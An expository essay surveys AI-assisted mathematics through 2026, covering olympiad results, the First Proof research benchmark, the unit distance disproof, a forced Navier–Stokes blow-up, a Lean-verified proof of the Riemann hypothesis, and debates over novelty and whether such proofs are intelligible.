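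In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. The earlier scores of 30 per cent or less came from a contest with different problems, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the different problems cannot explain such a large improvement. Barkeshli and colleagues report that within a few more months, several systems had solved nearly all the problems in collections from the Putnam competition.

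### First Proof

Olympiad problems are short and can be solved with a fairly standard set of methods. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own work, to test language models on research mathematics. One is whether a certain inequality holds for all polynomials whose roots are real numbers. They had solved each question in about five pages or less, but had never posted the answers or presented them in talks. They encrypted the answers and released them a week after the questions, in February 2026.

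In the organisers' tests beforehand, the best public models struggled with many of the ten questions when given one attempt. Barkeshli and colleagues report that AI systems then solved most of them within a week, but the organisers neither graded these solutions nor verified that the systems had worked without human help. Google's system Aletheia gave no solution to four of the questions, according to *RMA* (2026).

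They did both in a second round with ten new problems, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran four systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit, and thirty mathematicians refereed the results without knowing which system had produced them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable proof. The proof for one problem, about random processes, took a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on another problem, in metric geometry.

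The systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved problem 2 by adapting the proof of a similar theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor. Several solutions copied that paper's terms and labels without citing it. Keeping a solution off the internet therefore prevents a model from memorising it, but the model may still have been trained on something similar. The referees complained that solutions worked out routine parts in great detail and skipped the hardest steps. Olympiad judges had made a similar complaint a year earlier.

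In the third round, in October 2026, a system passed a problem if its average mark from the referees was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other systems four, three and zero. The top two systems and one other could search the web, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The problems and the marking had changed since June, so the rise in scores from one round to the next is not a precise measure of progress.

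### The unit distance problem

First Proof used problems that someone had already solved. In May 2026 a model settled a problem that had been open since 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Rescaling the grid gives more pairs. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point therefore has 16 others at distance √65, such as the one 1 across and 8 up and the one 4 across and 7 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances, so a large grid of n points has about 8n unit-distance pairs. With numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as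 n grows, and he conjectured that it must do so for any arrangement.

OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Each point in the grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with ones from more complicated number systems, whose additional symmetries produce more unit distances. It used known theorems of algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

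The model was a general-purpose one, not one built for mathematics. OpenAI's staff tested it on a collection of Erdős's problems that included this one, and it found the argument on its own. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) then published a shorter and somewhat more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

The model used old tools that had not been applied to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Thomas Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understood this kind of geometry better and answered "a moderated yes", because number theory turned out to be more relevant to it than anyone had suspected.

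### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force.

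Write u for the velocity of the fluid, p for its pressure and ν for its viscosity. The force f satisfies

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu,

where the terms on the right describe acceleration, the way the flow carries itself along, pressure and friction. It is therefore easy to get a flow that breaks down. One can write down such a flow and calculate the force it needs. Usually that force becomes infinite too, which the problem does not allow. The terms on the right have to grow without limit and yet cancel so exactly that f stays smooth.

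Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already come close. They added infinitely many layers to a flow, each with a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth. In a post about related work, Tao (2026) explained that the larger, slower movements in such a flow amplify small, rapid ones until the small ones dominate, and then the process repeats. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, and that AI supplied the missing step.

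OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, encouraged varied approaches, and passed the most useful findings from one group to another. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved most of their computing power to Navier–Stokes. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet. They worked out the proof 88 hours after the start, and another model took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

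It is less clear what the agents had learned from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems. OpenAI says that nobody looked at their work before they released it. It also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

The Lean proof establishes the theorem but does not necessarily verify the written argument published with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the written argument does not correspond to the Lean proof. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that a flow can break down even without an external force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and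 the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that their proof follows one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … wherever this converges, extended to other complex numbers s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the refined version of Gauss's estimate for the number of primes up to X is off by at most a constant times √X log X. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The hypothesis limits the estimate's error there to about 1.1 million, and the actual error is about 38,000. Such checks had always agreed with the hypothesis, but they could never cover every X.

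In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Building on decades of earlier research, Claude did raise the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November, Alpöge released a complete proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

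The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar problem about equations over finite number systems. To find an upper limit on the number of solutions, N, he constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at every solution. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so mN ≤ D and N ≤ D/m. For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

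This method's power comes from repeated zeros, and finding them involves differentiation. Nobody knew what it would mean to differentiate a whole number, so the method did not carry over to the primes.

Alpöge says he had seen how to combine two ideas in a much simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. There they replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift has roughly the same effect as one more repetition. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for primes up to X and supplied much of the technical argument in areas where Alpöge is not an expert.

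Torres reports that Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which took a single prompt each. The proof also uses a great deal of existing mathematics. Tao's first impression was that it needs the full power of modern work in two areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

### Checking 17 million lines

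Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Four things had to be right:

1. The formal statement has to be the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The files have to compile. Dozens of people compiled them without errors.
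3. The files have to prove that statement. Someone could otherwise change a definition so that a famous name belonged to a trivial claim. Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Every step has to be valid. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

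Rubinstein ran further checks at the University of Waterloo and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. One program tested all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on. These rely on Lean's built-in rules and its three standard axioms. One axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third lets it choose an element from any nonempty collection.

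On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. It also passed all the checks.

### Exact derivations and human literature

These results show that systems trained on data can carry out long, exact derivations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis applies formal rules over millions of lines without a mistake. Dong and colleagues had argued that systems trained on data could never be as reliable as symbolic logic, even for syllogisms.

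A defender of that view could argue, with some justification, that Lean provided the exactness. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of an error in each line and never corrected any, it would get 17 million lines right about once in 24 million attempts. A checker makes long proofs feasible by finding errors while they can still be repaired. But Lean only accepts or rejects steps, so Alpöge and Claude still had to find the steps that led to the theorem. The unit distance proof also shows that a model can get a difficult research argument right in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

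The older contrast between rules and human data still holds after these results. Logically, the Riemann hypothesis now follows from three axioms and the rules of Lean, but Claude did not find the proof by starting from them. It had trained on a large part of the mathematical literature, and the proof uses so many published results that Rubinstein has begun a census of them. The Navier–Stokes agents could look up papers while they worked.

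Nobody has shown that this reading was necessary, since no comparable system has tried these problems without it. The nearest evidence comes from Minimo, which started from axioms alone and got as far as S(n) + m = S(n + m). Minimo was tiny, so we can infer little from it about what a much larger system of that kind could do.

### Whether the models only rework known techniques

A May 2026 feature in *Nature* said that AI systems had mostly reworked known techniques. This was a fair description of the unit distance proof, as Bubeck's comment suggests. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians who examined that proof, told *Scientific American* that besides trying every known method, AI has the advantage of being able to persist in difficult calculations longer than people can without being overwhelmed.

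The judgement fits the later results less well. Getting a smooth force for Navier–Stokes required a step that the inventors of the method had not found. In the Riemann proof, the substitute for repeated zeros looks like a new idea, although Alpöge's analogy led to it and the theta lifts were known. Too few people have studied the rest of the proof in detail to say yet how new it is. In any case, most human proofs also combine known techniques. The objection would matter more if the models could solve only problems where the right combination was obvious, but these problems had defeated experts for decades.

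### New axioms and new concepts

Zahavy made a more specific objection in 2026, which Gangloff (2026) describes in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. Zahavy uses Peirce's division of reasoning into induction, deduction and abduction. He argues that language models have mastered induction, as the compression of data, and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack abduction, the step that produces the axioms. His example is Einstein, who arrived at the principle behind general relativity by imagining physical sensations, when he had hardly any data to generalise from and no theory to deduce it from. Zahavy suggests that models need a simulated world in which they can act.

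None of the 2026 proofs needed a new axiom, so they don't answer this objection, and it doesn't count against them. Most mathematicians never propose an axiom for all of mathematics. They often introduce new concepts, but Zahavy says little about how.

Gangloff's reply, from August 2026, takes up that question and argues that several different abilities are involved:

- Mathematicians can turn their own practice into an object of study, as Alan Turing did when he formalised what a clerk does when following a rulebook.
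- They can borrow from science. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to classify abstract systems.
- They can invent a concept to solve a problem, as Évariste Galois did with groups when he explained which equations have solutions in terms of roots.
- They can connect distant fields.

Gangloff thinks that current models are good at finding examples and carrying methods from one field to another, but can't invent a truly new kind of concept because they recombine what they have learned. The unit distance proof fits this description very well, since it connects two distant fields and produces a counterexample. The Navier–Stokes proof also produces an example, a flow that breaks down. But the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about every zero of a function, and no single example could prove it, so the pattern looks weaker than it did in August. Gangloff's main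 test is whether a proof introduces a new kind of object, and it remains unclear whether the Riemann proof does.

The claim that new concepts are out of reach in principle is harder to defend. Gangloff admits that it depends on the premise that models only recombine, which he infers from what AI has produced so far. Recombination may also be less limiting than it sounds, since every definition in Lean is a combination of earlier ones. A group, for instance, is a collection with an operation that obeys a few laws, all of which one can write in terms that existed before Galois. The hard part was seeing that this combination was worth naming. Gangloff makes a similar point about Turing, whose difficulty was choosing what to formalise. Fermat, the system that builds its own definitions, had the same difficulty, and the proofs of 2026 do not test whether large models have overcome it.

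### Proofs that nobody understands

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) object on different grounds. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use again. In the past, a logical proof was usually intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. They argue that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer about Navier–Stokes but not yet a solution. They made the same argument about the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

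They accept that a proof in Lean gives certainty. Their objection is therefore about what proofs are for, not whether the derivations are valid or whether a network can produce them. They also think the opposite failure is at least as serious. An insightful argument can hold up a field for years if nobody can tell whether it is complete.

The new proofs may provide more understanding over time. Nine mathematicians published their own account of the unit distance proof when OpenAI announced it. The Riemann proof shrank to less than a two-hundredth of its original length in five days, but the shorter Lean file is not yet an explanation. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but leaves their full proofs to Lean. Akshay Venkatesh, who once imagined a machine that would learn mathematics from the rules of deduction,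 worries that mathematicians who rely on AI may lose direct experience of understanding, as Quanta Magazine reports in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).
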